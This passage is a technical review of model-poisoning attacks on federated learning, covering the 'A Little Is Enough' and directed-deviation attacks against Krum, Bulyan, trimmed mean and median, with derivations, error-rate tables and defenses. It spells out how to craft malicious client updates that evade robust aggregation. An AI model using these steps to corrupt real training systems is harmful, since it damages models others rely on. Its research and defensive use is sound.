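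Xie and colleagues gave their attacker the exact average of the honest updates. Baruch and colleagues assumed only partial knowledge, and their attacker sends the same vector whether the server uses the trimmed mean, Krum or Bulyan. They studied distributed training with iid data. They consider this harder to attack than federated learning, where clients hold different kinds of data, which undermines the assumption behind all three rules.

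### Building the malicious update

The attack has four steps in each round.

1. Every malicious client computes the update that it would honestly send.
2. For each parameter $j$, the attacker calculates the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of these $m$ values.
3. The attacker chooses a number $z$, which depends on $n$ and $m$.
4. All malicious clients send the same vector, whose value for parameter $j$ is $v_j = \mu_j + z\,\sigma_j$.

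The reference update is therefore $\mu$, the perturbation direction is the vector of standard deviations, and $z$ is the scaling factor $\gamma$. Some later papers, such as *FedSECA* (2024), subtract the shift instead of adding it.

Suppose the honest gradients for one parameter average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $z = 1.75$ the malicious clients send 0.25, which has the wrong sign. If the honest average is +0.1, they send 0.45, which moves the parameter in the right direction but too far. The attack does harm without searching for the most harmful direction, because the noise is larger than the average gradient for many parameters.

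The estimates don't need to be precise. With 12 malicious clients and normally distributed values, the estimated mean is typically off by about 0.3 standard deviations and the estimated standard deviation by about 20%.

### How $z$ follows from the number of clients

Baruch and colleagues derived $z$ by asking how far the malicious value can move and still be the median. The malicious clients are a minority, so they need some honest clients on the far side of their value. The number they need is

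$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - m .$$

*Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) calls these honest clients "supporters". If honest values follow a normal distribution, the attacker can look up the largest $z$ at which $s$ of them are still likely to lie further out. The first version of the paper defines it by

$$z = \max\left\{ z : \Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n} \right\},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

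In the paper's example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious. They need $26 - 24 = 2$ supporters, so the fraction is $48/50 = 0.96$ and $z$ is 1.75. However, supporters can come only from the $n - m = 26$ honest clients, and on average just one of 26 normal values lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The fraction should therefore be $(n-m-s)/(n-m)$, which gives $24/26 \approx 0.923$ and a $z$ of about 1.43. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper quoted this form.

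Even then, two is only the average number of supporters. At least two honest values lie beyond 1.43 standard deviations for about 60 percent of parameters, which is less than the "high probability" Baruch and colleagues expected. But the attack doesn't fail for the other parameters. With a single supporter, the median is halfway between the malicious value and the next honest one.

Their experiments used 51 clients with far fewer attackers, and the formula then gives much smaller shifts than the ones they tested.

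| $n$ | $m$ | $s$ | $z$ from $(n-s)/n$ | $z$ from $(n-m-s)/(n-m)$ | $z$ in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 | none (worked example) |
| 51 | 12 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.5 (MNIST) |
| 51 | 10 | 16 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1.0 (CIFAR-10) |

Baruch and colleagues chose 1.5 as a cautious value below the 1.75 in their example, but that example has twice as many attackers as their MNIST test. About 3 of the 39 honest values lie beyond 1.5 standard deviations, and 14 would have to for the malicious value to become the median. The experiments therefore don't test the formula, and the attack's success in them needs another explanation. *FedSECA* also doesn't use the formula's value, which was ineffective with a small number of institutional clients, and instead uses one slightly above 1.0, chosen by trial.

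### Why Krum selects a vector that is wrong everywhere

The malicious vector is shifted in all $d$ parameters, but it can still have the lowest Krum score because honest updates are also far from one another. Baruch and colleagues point out that in a large model, even the best honest update has some values far from the mean. They do not prove that Krum will choose the malicious vector, but the distances used earlier for the single-parameter attack give an estimate.

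If honest updates have independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$, and the squared distance between the malicious vector and an honest update is about $(1 + z^2)\,d\sigma^2$. When $z$ is below 1, the malicious vector is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to each other.

The $m-1$ identical copies again lower the malicious score. For $z \ge 1$, the two scores are about

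$$\underbrace{(n-2m-1)(1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2}_{\text{malicious}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{2(n-m-2)\,d\sigma^2}_{\text{honest}},$$

and the malicious one is lower when

$$z < \sqrt{\frac{n-3}{n-2m-1}} .$$

For a single attacker the limit is 1, which fits Baruch and colleagues' observation that one malicious client is enough against Krum. With 51 clients, the limit rises to 1.26 for ten attackers and 1.36 for twelve. With the smallest number of clients that Krum allows, $n = 2m+3$, the limit is $\sqrt{m}$. The total length of the shift is then $\sqrt{md}\,\sigma$, the same as in the single-parameter attack, but spread over all parameters.

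This spreading defeats Bulyan's extra protection because no single value is extreme and because Bulyan's first stage, which runs Krum repeatedly, tends to pick the malicious vectors.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Baruch and colleagues copied the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the Bulyan paper. Without an attack or a defense, the networks reached 96.1 percent accuracy on MNIST and 59.6 percent on CIFAR-10. All accuracies are the highest a model reached in any round.

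A Little Is Enough first measured how much a shift harms the model when there are no unshifted updates to dilute it. All 51 clients shifted their updates by $z$ standard deviations, and the server took the plain mean.

| Dataset | $z = 0$ | $z = 0.5$ | $z = 1$ | $z = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

CIFAR-10 is much more sensitive. Baruch and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, since clients' updates quickly converge on the right direction for handwritten digits but vary more for photographs. The greater variation increases $\sigma$, which permits a larger shift.

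In the MNIST test, 12 malicious clients shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations. Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the plain mean. The paper plots the results without giving the accuracies as numbers. By the estimate above, Krum should have narrowly rejected these vectors, because 1.5 exceeds the limit of 1.36. Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected them, so the estimate is too favourable to Krum. Real gradient noise differs in size between clients and is not independent across parameters.

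On CIFAR-10, 20 percent of the clients (about ten) were malicious, and the shift was one standard deviation. The paper reports that accuracy "dropped by" 28 percent with the plain mean and by 66 percent with Krum. These must be relative drops, because a model that starts at 59.6 percent cannot lose 66 percentage points. The table converts them into accuracies and attack impact. Its last column is an estimate, explained below, of how far the attack moves the server's result.

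| Rule | Relative drop | Accuracy | Attack impact (points) | Estimated shift of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% | 43% | 17 | 0.2σ |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% | 27 | 0.5σ |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% | 31 | 0.8σ |
| Krum | 66% | 20% | 39 | 1.0σ |

With Krum, the model reached 20 percent accuracy, almost exactly what it reached when every client shifted its values by one standard deviation. We would expect this if Krum picked a malicious vector in nearly every round.

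All four drops are relative to the plain mean's accuracy without an attack, so for the robust rules they include any accuracy lost to the rule itself. That loss is probably small. Baruch and colleagues also used the method to plant backdoors, with shifts of about 0.2 standard deviations, and in one such test Krum and Bulyan still reached about 54 percent accuracy on ordinary images. The rules alone therefore seem to account for no more than about five percentage points of the drops.

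Krum's accuracy fell by 33 percent, to about 40 percent, when only 5 percent of the clients (two or three out of 51) were malicious. At 10 percent, Baruch and colleagues found major losses for all the robust rules they tested.

### Why the plain mean did best

The plain mean dilutes the attack. On MNIST, 24 percent of the clients shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations, so the average moved by only about $0.24 \times 1.5 = 0.36$ standard deviations. If a robust rule discards honest updates and keeps the malicious ones, the malicious ones make up a larger share of what remains, and the attack becomes stronger.

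The estimates in the table show how this works for CIFAR-10. They assume normally distributed noise, with 41 honest clients and 10 malicious ones that all send a value one standard deviation above the mean.

- The plain mean moves by $10/51$, or about 0.2 standard deviations.
- The trimmed mean in these experiments averages the $n - 2m = 31$ values closest to the median. The ten malicious values pull the median up by about 0.3 standard deviations, which brings it closer to them. The rule then keeps all ten and drops about 20 honest values, most of them low ones. The result moves by about 0.5.
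- Bulyan selects 31 updates in its first stage, of which ten may be malicious, and averages the 11 values closest to their median. If all the malicious updates are among those selected, about half of the 11 values are malicious, and the result moves by about 0.8.
- Krum outputs the malicious vector, which is a shift of 1.0.

This order matches the measured one. Baruch and colleagues explain Bulyan's weakness in a similar way. They say that malicious clients, who were 24 percent of the total on MNIST, could make up as much as 48 percent of the updates Bulyan selects. The exact maximum is 44 percent, because Bulyan selects 27 updates and 12 clients were malicious. Bulyan's second stage then averages only three values per parameter.

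The trimmed mean in these tests is the variant from Bulyan's second stage. The standard version drops ten values at each end, and by the same calculation it would move by only about 0.3 standard deviations. It would still do worse than the plain mean, but by a smaller margin than the Bulyan variant, although Baruch and colleagues expected all variants to behave alike.

The calculation fits MNIST less well. There the malicious values are at the very edge of what the trimmed mean keeps, and the calculation predicts that they shift it by about 0.3, slightly less than they shift the plain mean. The plain mean still did better, so normal noise cannot fully explain the result.

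Averaging is still unsafe because a single client can control the mean with one extreme update. Baruch and colleagues describe a hybrid attack in which one malicious client sends an extreme vector to ruin the plain mean, while the others send the small shift to harm the robust rules. If the server uses a robust rule, the attacker wastes only one client.

Plain averaging is easier to justify when attackers cannot send arbitrary updates. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) examines clients that follow the protocol but compute their updates from wrongly labelled data. It proves that the error of the plain mean is bounded in this setting and can be smaller than that of robust aggregation rules when clients' data differ enough. The proof does not cover model poisoning, in which attackers can send any update.

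### Choosing a better shift

A larger $z$ can do less harm. With 12 attackers among 51 clients and normal noise, a shift of one standard deviation would move the tested trimmed mean by almost 0.6 standard deviations. The shift of 1.5 standard deviations used on MNIST would move it about half as far, because the rule discards most of the malicious values.

Later researchers therefore search for the best value of $z$, which tests a defense more strictly than a fixed $z$ does. In *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024), the simulated attacker tries a range of values in every round and uses the best one. The attacker in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) picks the value that moves the server's result furthest from the honest mean. Such a search requires knowing the honest updates and the server's rule, whereas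 the original attack was practical because it needed only partial knowledge and did not depend on the rule.

### The reviewers' objections

A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) asked whether its main finding was a tautology: "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work". The reviewer wanted to know exactly what was wrong with the hypothesis, and suspected that honest updates vary too much for robust statistics to work. The meta-reviewer called the attack a useful contribution but asked for a clearer threat model, because some of the defenses might still be robust in their original setting.

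The objection is logically correct for Krum, whose proof requires noise that is small compared with the gradient. But an operator needs to know whether real training meets that condition. The central point of the abstract in the final version of *A Little Is Enough* is that the variance is high enough for the attack even on MNIST. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* compares the noise measured over the first 100 training steps, at several batch sizes, with the limits for Multi-Krum and another rule. It says that a server becomes vulnerable to attacks such as A Little Is Enough when the noise exceeds those limits.

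The objection applies less well to the trimmed mean. Normally distributed values satisfy the assumptions of Yin and colleagues, yet by the calculation above, the attack still shifts the standard rule's output by 0.3 standard deviations in every parameter. Their theorem allows an error of that size, so the attack can work even when the theorem's assumptions hold.

If variance is the cause, reducing it should help, and recent tests support this. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) reports experiments with 20 clients, eight of them malicious, under four attacks including this one. Two methods that use a two-stage form of momentum kept the variance of honest messages low and converged quickly.

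Another reviewer objected to the claim that the attack defeats all existing defenses, because the paper had not tested DRACO (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which has clients repeat each other's work instead of relying on statistics. In its simplest form, the server gives the same data to a group of $2m+1$ clients. Honest clients return identical gradients, and since at most $m$ clients can lie, a majority vote always recovers the correct gradient. A Little Is Enough cannot work against DRACO because the vote rejects malicious gradients however small their deviation.

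Chen and colleagues proved that any scheme that guarantees exact recovery needs at least $2m+1$ copies of each computation, which means 25 copies for 12 malicious clients. DRACO also requires the server to decide which data each client processes, which it cannot do in federated learning. So although DRACO counters the claim about "all existing defenses", a federated server cannot use it.

The same limit applies to *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019), a successor that needs less computation. It uses groups of only three clients, takes a majority vote in each group and applies a robust rule to the winning updates. Rajput and colleagues tested it against A Little Is Enough with five malicious clients out of 45, tuning the learning rate separately for each method.

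| Rule | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |
| Median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |

Rajput and colleagues state that DETOX requires the server to own the data and is not yet suitable for federated learning. Its guarantees also depend on malicious clients being randomly spread across the groups. In *ByzShield*, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) let the attacker choose which clients to control. With 25 clients in groups of five, nine well-placed attackers win the vote in three of the five groups. DETOX's accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to 10 percent, no better than guessing, even though the attackers sent only reversed gradients.

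The DETOX results also help answer the complaint that the original experiments were too small. Rajput and colleagues used larger networks, including ResNet-18, with only 11 percent attackers, and all three robust rules still failed badly. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), which calls A Little Is Enough the hardest of the earlier attacks, describes another independent test on a CIFAR-10 model that reaches 91.7 percent accuracy when the server uses only honest gradients. The paper repeats the attack with 24 attackers among 50 clients and a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations, with similar results.

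*A Little Is Enough* also argues that no rule that looks at a single round can defend against the attack, because the malicious values are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. This is true of each parameter separately but not of the whole vector. An honest update is above the average in some parameters and below it in others, while the malicious one is above it in all of them. Spectral filters can look for this pattern, but Krum and the trimmed mean don't.

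A third reviewer asked whether the 12 malicious clients in the experiments had seen the honest updates. If they had, the experiments would not support the claim that partial knowledge is enough. The algorithm in the first version uses only the malicious clients' own updates, and the authors chose 1.5 partly to allow for errors in estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Both details suggest that the clients had only partial knowledge, though the authors did not state this explicitly for the experiments in that version.

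## Directed deviation: pushing every parameter against its direction of change

A Little Is Enough shifts every parameter upwards in every round, even though training would have moved many of them upwards anyway. Fang and colleagues avoid this waste in an attack presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2020, which chooses a direction for each parameter separately. The attacker works out whether a parameter is about to rise or fall, then pushes it the other way as far as the server's aggregation rule allows. Fang and colleagues called this aim "directed deviation". The attack is tailored to the server's rule, which the attacker writes into an optimization problem and solves again in every round.

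### The optimization problem

In this attack the clients send changed models instead of gradients. Let $w_t$ be the current model, $w_i$ the model that client $i$ would honestly send, and $w = A(w_1, \dots, w_n)$ the model that the server would compute if nobody cheated. For each parameter $j$, the sign $s_j$ is 1 if the parameter would rise from $w_t$ to $w$, and −1 if it would fall. The first $m$ clients are malicious and replace their models with $w'_1, \dots, w'_m$, chosen to solve

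$$\max_{w'_1, \dots, w'_m} \; s^{T}(w - w') \quad \text{subject to} \quad w' = A(w'_1, \dots, w'_m, w_{m+1}, \dots, w_n).$$

The objective adds up how far the attack moves each parameter against the direction it would have changed without the attack. If a parameter would have risen, lowering it increases the total and raising it further reduces the total. Inner product manipulation also works against the direction of training, but it gives more weight to parameters with large gradients. Directed deviation uses only the sign of each change, so a parameter about to change by 0.0001 counts as much as one about to change by 0.1.

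### One parameter under the trimmed mean

Suppose a parameter is currently 0.25 and five honest clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The attacker controls two more clients, which would have sent 0.25 and 0.35 without the attack. The server drops the two lowest and two highest values and averages the other three.

| The two malicious clients send | Values the server averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
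| 0.25 and 0.35 (their honest values) | 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 0.06 and 0.08 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| −1,000 and −1,000 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 |

Without the attack, the parameter would rise from 0.25 to 0.3. When both malicious values lie just below the smallest honest one, the parameter instead falls to 0.2. The median of the seven values also falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

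The full-knowledge attack on both rules does this for every parameter. If $s_j = 1$, all malicious clients send values below the smallest honest value, and if $s_j = -1$, they send values above the largest. How far the values lie beyond the honest extreme doesn't affect the result, as the row with −1,000 shows, but Fang and colleagues keep them close to it so that the server does not notice them as outliers. For example, when the smallest honest value is positive, they draw the malicious values at random between half that value and the value itself.

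This solves the optimization problem exactly for one round. A trimmed mean never rises when one of its inputs falls, so the attacker gets the lowest possible result by making every malicious value as low as possible. If the server trims exactly $m$ values at each end, it removes all the malicious values from the low end and the $m$ largest honest values from the high end. The attack still works because the server then averages only the $n - 2m$ smallest honest values.

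For normally distributed honest values with 20 malicious clients out of 100, that average lies about 0.42 standard deviations below the honest mean. The median shifts by about 0.32 standard deviations. Under these assumptions, no attacker can shift either rule further in a single round. The estimated shift for A Little Is Enough against the standard trimmed mean, with almost the same share of attackers, was 0.3.

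### Why the direction matters

Fang and colleagues also tried an undirected version, in which the attacker moves the result as far as possible from $w$ in either direction. They compared the two versions on a logistic regression classifier for MNIST.

| Error rate | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Undirected deviation | 87% | 10% | 12% |
| Directed deviation | 80% | 52% | 29% |

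The one-parameter example suggests why the undirected attack fails against the trimmed mean and the median. Results of 0.2 and 0.4 are equally far from 0.3, so an undirected attacker has no reason to prefer either. But 0.4 only moves the parameter faster in the direction it was already moving. Across thousands of parameters, many pushes help training, which may be why the error rates were slightly lower than with no attack.

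Krum is different because it outputs one client's whole vector. The undirected attack on Krum lowers all parameters by the same amount, so if Krum selects the malicious model, every parameter falls by that amount. Over many rounds, this drift ruins the model even though the attacker ignores the direction of training.

### Searching for a model that Krum accepts

For Krum, the attacker cannot solve the problem exactly, because the local model Krum selects depends on all the distances between models at once. Fang and colleagues simplify the problem in two ways.

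1. They restrict the malicious model to $w'_1 = w_t - \lambda s$. This is the current model with every parameter moved by the same amount $\lambda$ against its natural direction. In the terms used for the other attacks, the perturbation direction is $-s$ and $\lambda$ is the scaling factor $\gamma$.
2. They let the other $m-1$ malicious clients support $w'_1$ by sending nearly the same model. For its Krum score, $w'_1$ then needs only $n-2m-1$ honest neighbours instead of $n-m-2$. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, that means 59 instead of 78.

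The attacker now only has to find the largest $\lambda$ for which Krum selects $w'_1$. Starting from $w_t$ helps because the round makes no progress if Krum selects $w'_1$, even at $\lambda = 0$. The researchers also tried starting from the model that Krum would have selected without the attack, but this was less effective.

The search needs a starting value, which comes from a theorem. If Krum selects $w'_1$, then

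$$\lambda \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{(n-2m-1)\,d}\;\min_{i}\sum_{l \in \tilde N(i)} \lVert w_l - w_i \rVert^2} \;+\; \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\max_{i} \lVert w_i - w_t \rVert ,$$

where $i$ runs over the honest clients and $\tilde N(i)$ is the set of the $n-m-2$ honest models nearest to $w_i$.

In the proof, the malicious model $w'_1$ is at distance $\sqrt d\,\lambda$ from $w_t$ because each of its $d$ parameters has moved by $\lambda$. By the triangle inequality, its distance from any honest model is at least $\sqrt d\,\lambda$ minus that model's own distance from $w_t$. A large $\lambda$ therefore puts all $n-2m-1$ honest neighbours far away and makes the malicious model's score high. For Krum to select $w'_1$, this score must not exceed the lowest honest score. Solving that inequality for $\lambda$ gives the bound, which the attacker can calculate from the honest models alone.

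The attacker starts with $\lambda$ at the bound and runs Krum on the full set of models. If Krum rejects $w'_1$, the attacker halves $\lambda$ and tries again, and gives up only if $\lambda$ drops below 0.00001. Finally, the other malicious clients send random vectors within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $w'_1$, because identical models would be easy to detect.

Halving can settle on a deviation well below the largest one Krum would accept. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the honest models differ by independent noise whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is much larger than their average change. The theorem's bound is then about $2.6\sigma$, while the earlier estimate puts Krum's limit at $1.28\sigma$. The first halving gives $1.31\sigma$, which Krum narrowly rejects, and the second gives $0.66\sigma$, about half of what Krum would have accepted. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later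 replaced the halving with a finer search.

### Attacking without seeing the honest models

With partial knowledge, the attacker estimates the server's result by averaging the models the malicious clients would have sent if they were honest. If parameter $j$ is larger in this average than in $w_t$, the attacker sets $s_j = 1$, and otherwise $s_j = -1$. In tests of the trimmed mean on MNIST with a neural network, where a fifth of the clients were malicious, the attacker guessed the sign correctly for 72 percent of the parameters with 50 clients and 76 percent with 100.

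For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker also has to estimate the range of the honest values. It calculates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$ from its own models. It then draws values between $\mu_j - 4\sigma_j$ and $\mu_j - 3\sigma_j$ if the parameter is about to rise, or between $\mu_j + 3\sigma_j$ and $\mu_j + 4\sigma_j$ if it is about to fall. If there are 80 honest clients and their values are normally distributed, a value three standard deviations from the mean lies beyond all of theirs on that side with a probability of 90 percent. At four standard deviations, the probability is more than 99 percent.

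For Krum, the attacker simulates the selection, using its own $m$ honest models in place of the honest clients' models. It searches for a $\lambda$ at which Krum would select $w'_1$ over these models. If there is none, it adds more copies of $w'_1$ to the pool, one at a time, until Krum selects one.

### Error rates on four datasets

Fang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious in every round, and averaged each result over 50 runs. They told the server exactly how many clients were malicious. Besides MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CH-MNIST (5,000 images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer), and a table of 569 breast cancer diagnoses.

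They made the data non-iid by dividing the clients into as many groups as there are classes and sending each example to its class's group with a set probability. This probability is the "degree" of non-iid data, and it was 0.5 by default. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) give the example of the digit 5, which goes to group 5 with probability 0.5 and to each of the nine other groups with probability of about 0.056. With ten classes, a degree of 0.1 makes the data iid.

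The table compares the error rates, in percent, of directed deviation and two simpler attacks. In the Gaussian attack, each malicious client draws every parameter from a normal distribution fitted to the honest values. Label flipping, which Yin and colleagues used, poisons the training data by reversing labels.

| Data and model | Rule | No attack | Gaussian | Label flipping | Directed, partial knowledge | Directed, full knowledge |
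|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Krum | 14 | 13 | 13 | 72 | 80 |
| | Trimmed mean | 12 | 11 | 13 | 23 | 52 |
| | Median | 13 | 13 | 15 | 19 | 29 |
| MNIST, neural network | Krum | 11 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| | Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| | Median | 6 | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | Krum | 16 | 16 | 16 | 90 | 91 |
| | Trimmed mean | 10 | 10 | 12 | 26 | 28 |
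| | Median | 9 | 12 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | Krum | 29 | 30 | 43 | 73 | 81 |
| | Trimmed mean | 17 | 25 | 37 | 69 | 69 |
| | Median | 17 | 20 | 17 | 57 | 63 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | Krum | 3 | 4 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| | Trimmed mean | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| | Median | 3 | 3 | 4 | 17 | 18 |

Krum fails almost completely on the three image datasets, losing between 52 and 75 points when the attacker has full knowledge. On Fashion-MNIST, its model is no better than random guessing. The trimmed mean and the median lose between 16 and 52 points on the same datasets. Neither is consistently safer, although the calculation for normal values favours the median.

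Partial knowledge is often enough for the attacker. Having only partial knowledge reduces the attack's impact by at most eight points against Krum and has little effect on most of the neural network results. The clearest exception is the trimmed mean with logistic regression, where the impact drops from 40 points to 11.

The attacks have the smallest impacts on the breast cancer data, 13 to 15 points with full knowledge. Fang and colleagues suggest that error rates may depend on the number of features, which is only 30 here. Another possible reason is that this was the only one of the four datasets with iid clients, because it has two classes and a degree of 0.5 distributes the examples evenly between two groups.

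### What strengthens or weakens the attack

On MNIST, the attacks became effective once more than 10 to 15 percent of the clients were malicious. More strongly non-iid data raised the error rates for the trimmed mean and the median, while Krum's fluctuated without a clear trend. Two server-side changes weakened the attack. Having clients take more training steps between rounds made their models differ less, which narrowed the range of values attackers could use, though with ten steps the attack still raised the median's error rate by more than 30 percent. Trimming more values than there were attackers also helped, but slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

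The main results use the model from the last round. In a separate test on MNIST with a neural network, keeping the model with the lowest test error from any round reduced the impact of the partial-knowledge attack on the median from 22 points to 5, but the impact of the full-knowledge attack remained at 26. Krum still lost about 60 points under either attack. Training error kept falling under attack, so a server could not have relied on a sudden rise to tell it when to return to an earlier model.

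The paper also shows that an attacker can do more damage by writing updates directly than by poisoning data. Back-gradient optimization, then the leading method for finding harmful training examples, took ten days on a graphics processor to produce 240 poisoned examples for a training set of 6,000 MNIST images. These raised the error rate from 10 to 16 percent in centralized training, but by at most two percentage points in federated training under Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. Directed deviation with partial knowledge raised it by 62, 15 and 6 points, respectively.

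### Rules the attacker did not expect

An attacker who does not know the rule can assume one. Fang and colleagues tested this with partial knowledge and logistic regression on MNIST.

| Attack built for | Impact on Krum | Impact on trimmed mean | Impact on median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 56 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| Trimmed mean | 0 points | 13 points | 7 points |

They say the Krum attack transfers well because the error rates rise by 25 and 38 percent in relative terms, but the absolute increases are small, at three and five percentage points. The trimmed-mean attack has no effect on Krum because its values lie three to four standard deviations from the mean in every parameter, which puts the malicious model much further from the honest models than they are from each other.

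Attacks transfer better between related rules. The attack built for Krum raised Bulyan's error rate from 14 percent to 36 percent with partial knowledge and 38 percent with full knowledge. Bulyan selects 60 models in its first stage, which can include all 20 malicious ones. It then averages only 20 values per parameter, and the malicious values are close together and not extreme. This result contradicts Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's statement that the attack has no noticeable impact unless the attacker knows the rule.

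An attacker that knows the aggregation rule can put it into the optimization problem, whatever the rule is. Cao and colleagues did this to test FLTrust, their own defense, in which the server computes an update from about 100 clean examples and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. No exact solution is available, so they improved the malicious updates step by step, using random trial changes to estimate which way to move. With 60 percent of the clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate on MNIST stayed at 4 percent, the same as for ordinary averaging without an attack. They state that the search converged, but it took only 100 steps for each malicious update in a space of more than 100,000 dimensions, so a stronger search might have found a more harmful update.

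### Later tests disagree about its strength

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found much smaller effects, mostly on iid data. On MNIST with full knowledge, directed deviation lowered accuracy by 20.5 points under Krum, but by only 1.8 under the trimmed mean and 1.7 under the median. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, the losses were 6.0, 1.8 and 0.2 points, respectively. They conclude that the attack works on the artificial non-iid data of the original paper but poorly on iid data and on highly imbalanced non-iid data.

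Other experiments contradict this for Krum. The comparison with back-gradient optimization used 6,000 images distributed at random, which makes the data iid, and Krum still performed more than 60 points worse under directed deviation. Cao and colleagues report that the attack raised Krum's error rate on iid MNIST from 10 to 90 percent.

Several differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measure accuracy in the best round, which favours the defender. Their MNIST batches are about three times as large, so honest updates vary less. The version of the attack they describe also starts from the average honest gradient instead of the unchanged model, and a similar starting point was less effective against Krum in the original work.

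The low figures are more believable for the trimmed mean and the median. The attack is optimal against these rules in each round, but not necessarily over a whole training run. When honest updates are noisy, the sign $s_j$ can change at random between rounds, and the attacker's pushes in opposite directions then cancel out. *PoisonedFL* (2024) describes this self-cancellation as a general weakness of earlier model poisoning attacks and proposes keeping the direction the same throughout training.

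More recent comparisons don't settle the matter. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the Krum version of the attack, starting from the unchanged model, against 17 defenses. On non-iid CIFAR-10, with clients sending single gradients, it lowered average accuracy over the defenses from 63.0 to 29.1 percent, the largest drop caused by any of the eight attacks. The paper ranks it among the strongest attacks on both iid and non-iid data. On MNIST, however, five other attacks did more damage on average. The paper's "Gaussian" attack, which also ranks highly, sends pure random noise and is unrelated to the mild baseline in the table of error rates. *XFED* (2026) compares directed deviation with Min-Max, a 2021 attack that does not need to know the aggregation rule, in eight test setups with the trimmed mean. Directed deviation had the larger impact in four of them and Min-Max in the other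 four.

### Rejecting models by error rate or loss

Fang and colleagues also proposed two defenses, adapted from methods for removing poisoned training data. Both defenses assume that the server has a small labelled validation set and knows $m$. In each round the server does the following.

1. It applies its robust rule to all $n$ models.
2. For each client, it applies the rule again without that client's model.
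3. It compares the two results on the validation examples, to see how much including the client makes the model worse.
4. It removes the $m$ clients that do the most harm and applies the robust rule to the rest.

Error-rate-based rejection measures harm by the share of wrong answers, and loss-based rejection by the loss. A third version, Union, removes every client that either method would remove. The researchers tested all three against partial-knowledge attacks on logistic regression trained on MNIST, using 100 validation examples. The table gives error rates in percent.

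| Rule and defense | No attack | Attack built for Krum | Attack built for trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum alone | 14 | 72 | 13 |
| Krum, error rate | 14 | 62 | 13 |
| Krum, loss | 14 | 58 | 14 |
| Krum, Union | 14 | 48 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean alone | 12 | 15 | 23 |
| Trimmed mean, error rate | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| Trimmed mean, loss | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Trimmed mean, Union | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Median alone | 13 | 17 | 19 |
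| Median, error rate | 13 | 21 | 25 |
| Median, loss | 13 | 20 | 13 |
| Median, Union | 13 | 19 | 14 |

Loss-based rejection completely stops the attack built for the trimmed mean, whether the server uses the trimmed mean or the median. Rejection by error rate barely helps and sometimes does harm. This is probably because leaving out one client in 100 hardly changes the model, and the error rate on 100 validation examples can change only in steps of one percentage point, whereas the loss reflects much smaller changes.

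Even with the best of the defenses, Krum's error rate is still 48 percent, because the supporting models are near-copies of the malicious model that Krum selects. If the server leaves out that model, Krum can select one of the 19 near-copies instead, with almost the same result. Each malicious client therefore appears harmless when the server tests it alone. Against the attack built for Krum, all three defenses even make the trimmed mean and the median slightly worse, because they remove honest clients.

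### The argument from arbitrarily large updates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call these defenses "fundamentally broken" and give a simple attack, in which every malicious client sends the average honest update plus an arbitrarily large vector. In their explanation, the server uses Multi-Krum, which discards all the malicious updates because they are so far from the honest ones, and still does so when the server leaves one of them out. The model is therefore almost the same with or without any given client, so malicious clients get about the same score as honest ones. The server has to remove some clients based on these scores, so a few malicious ones are likely to remain, and their huge updates ruin the model.

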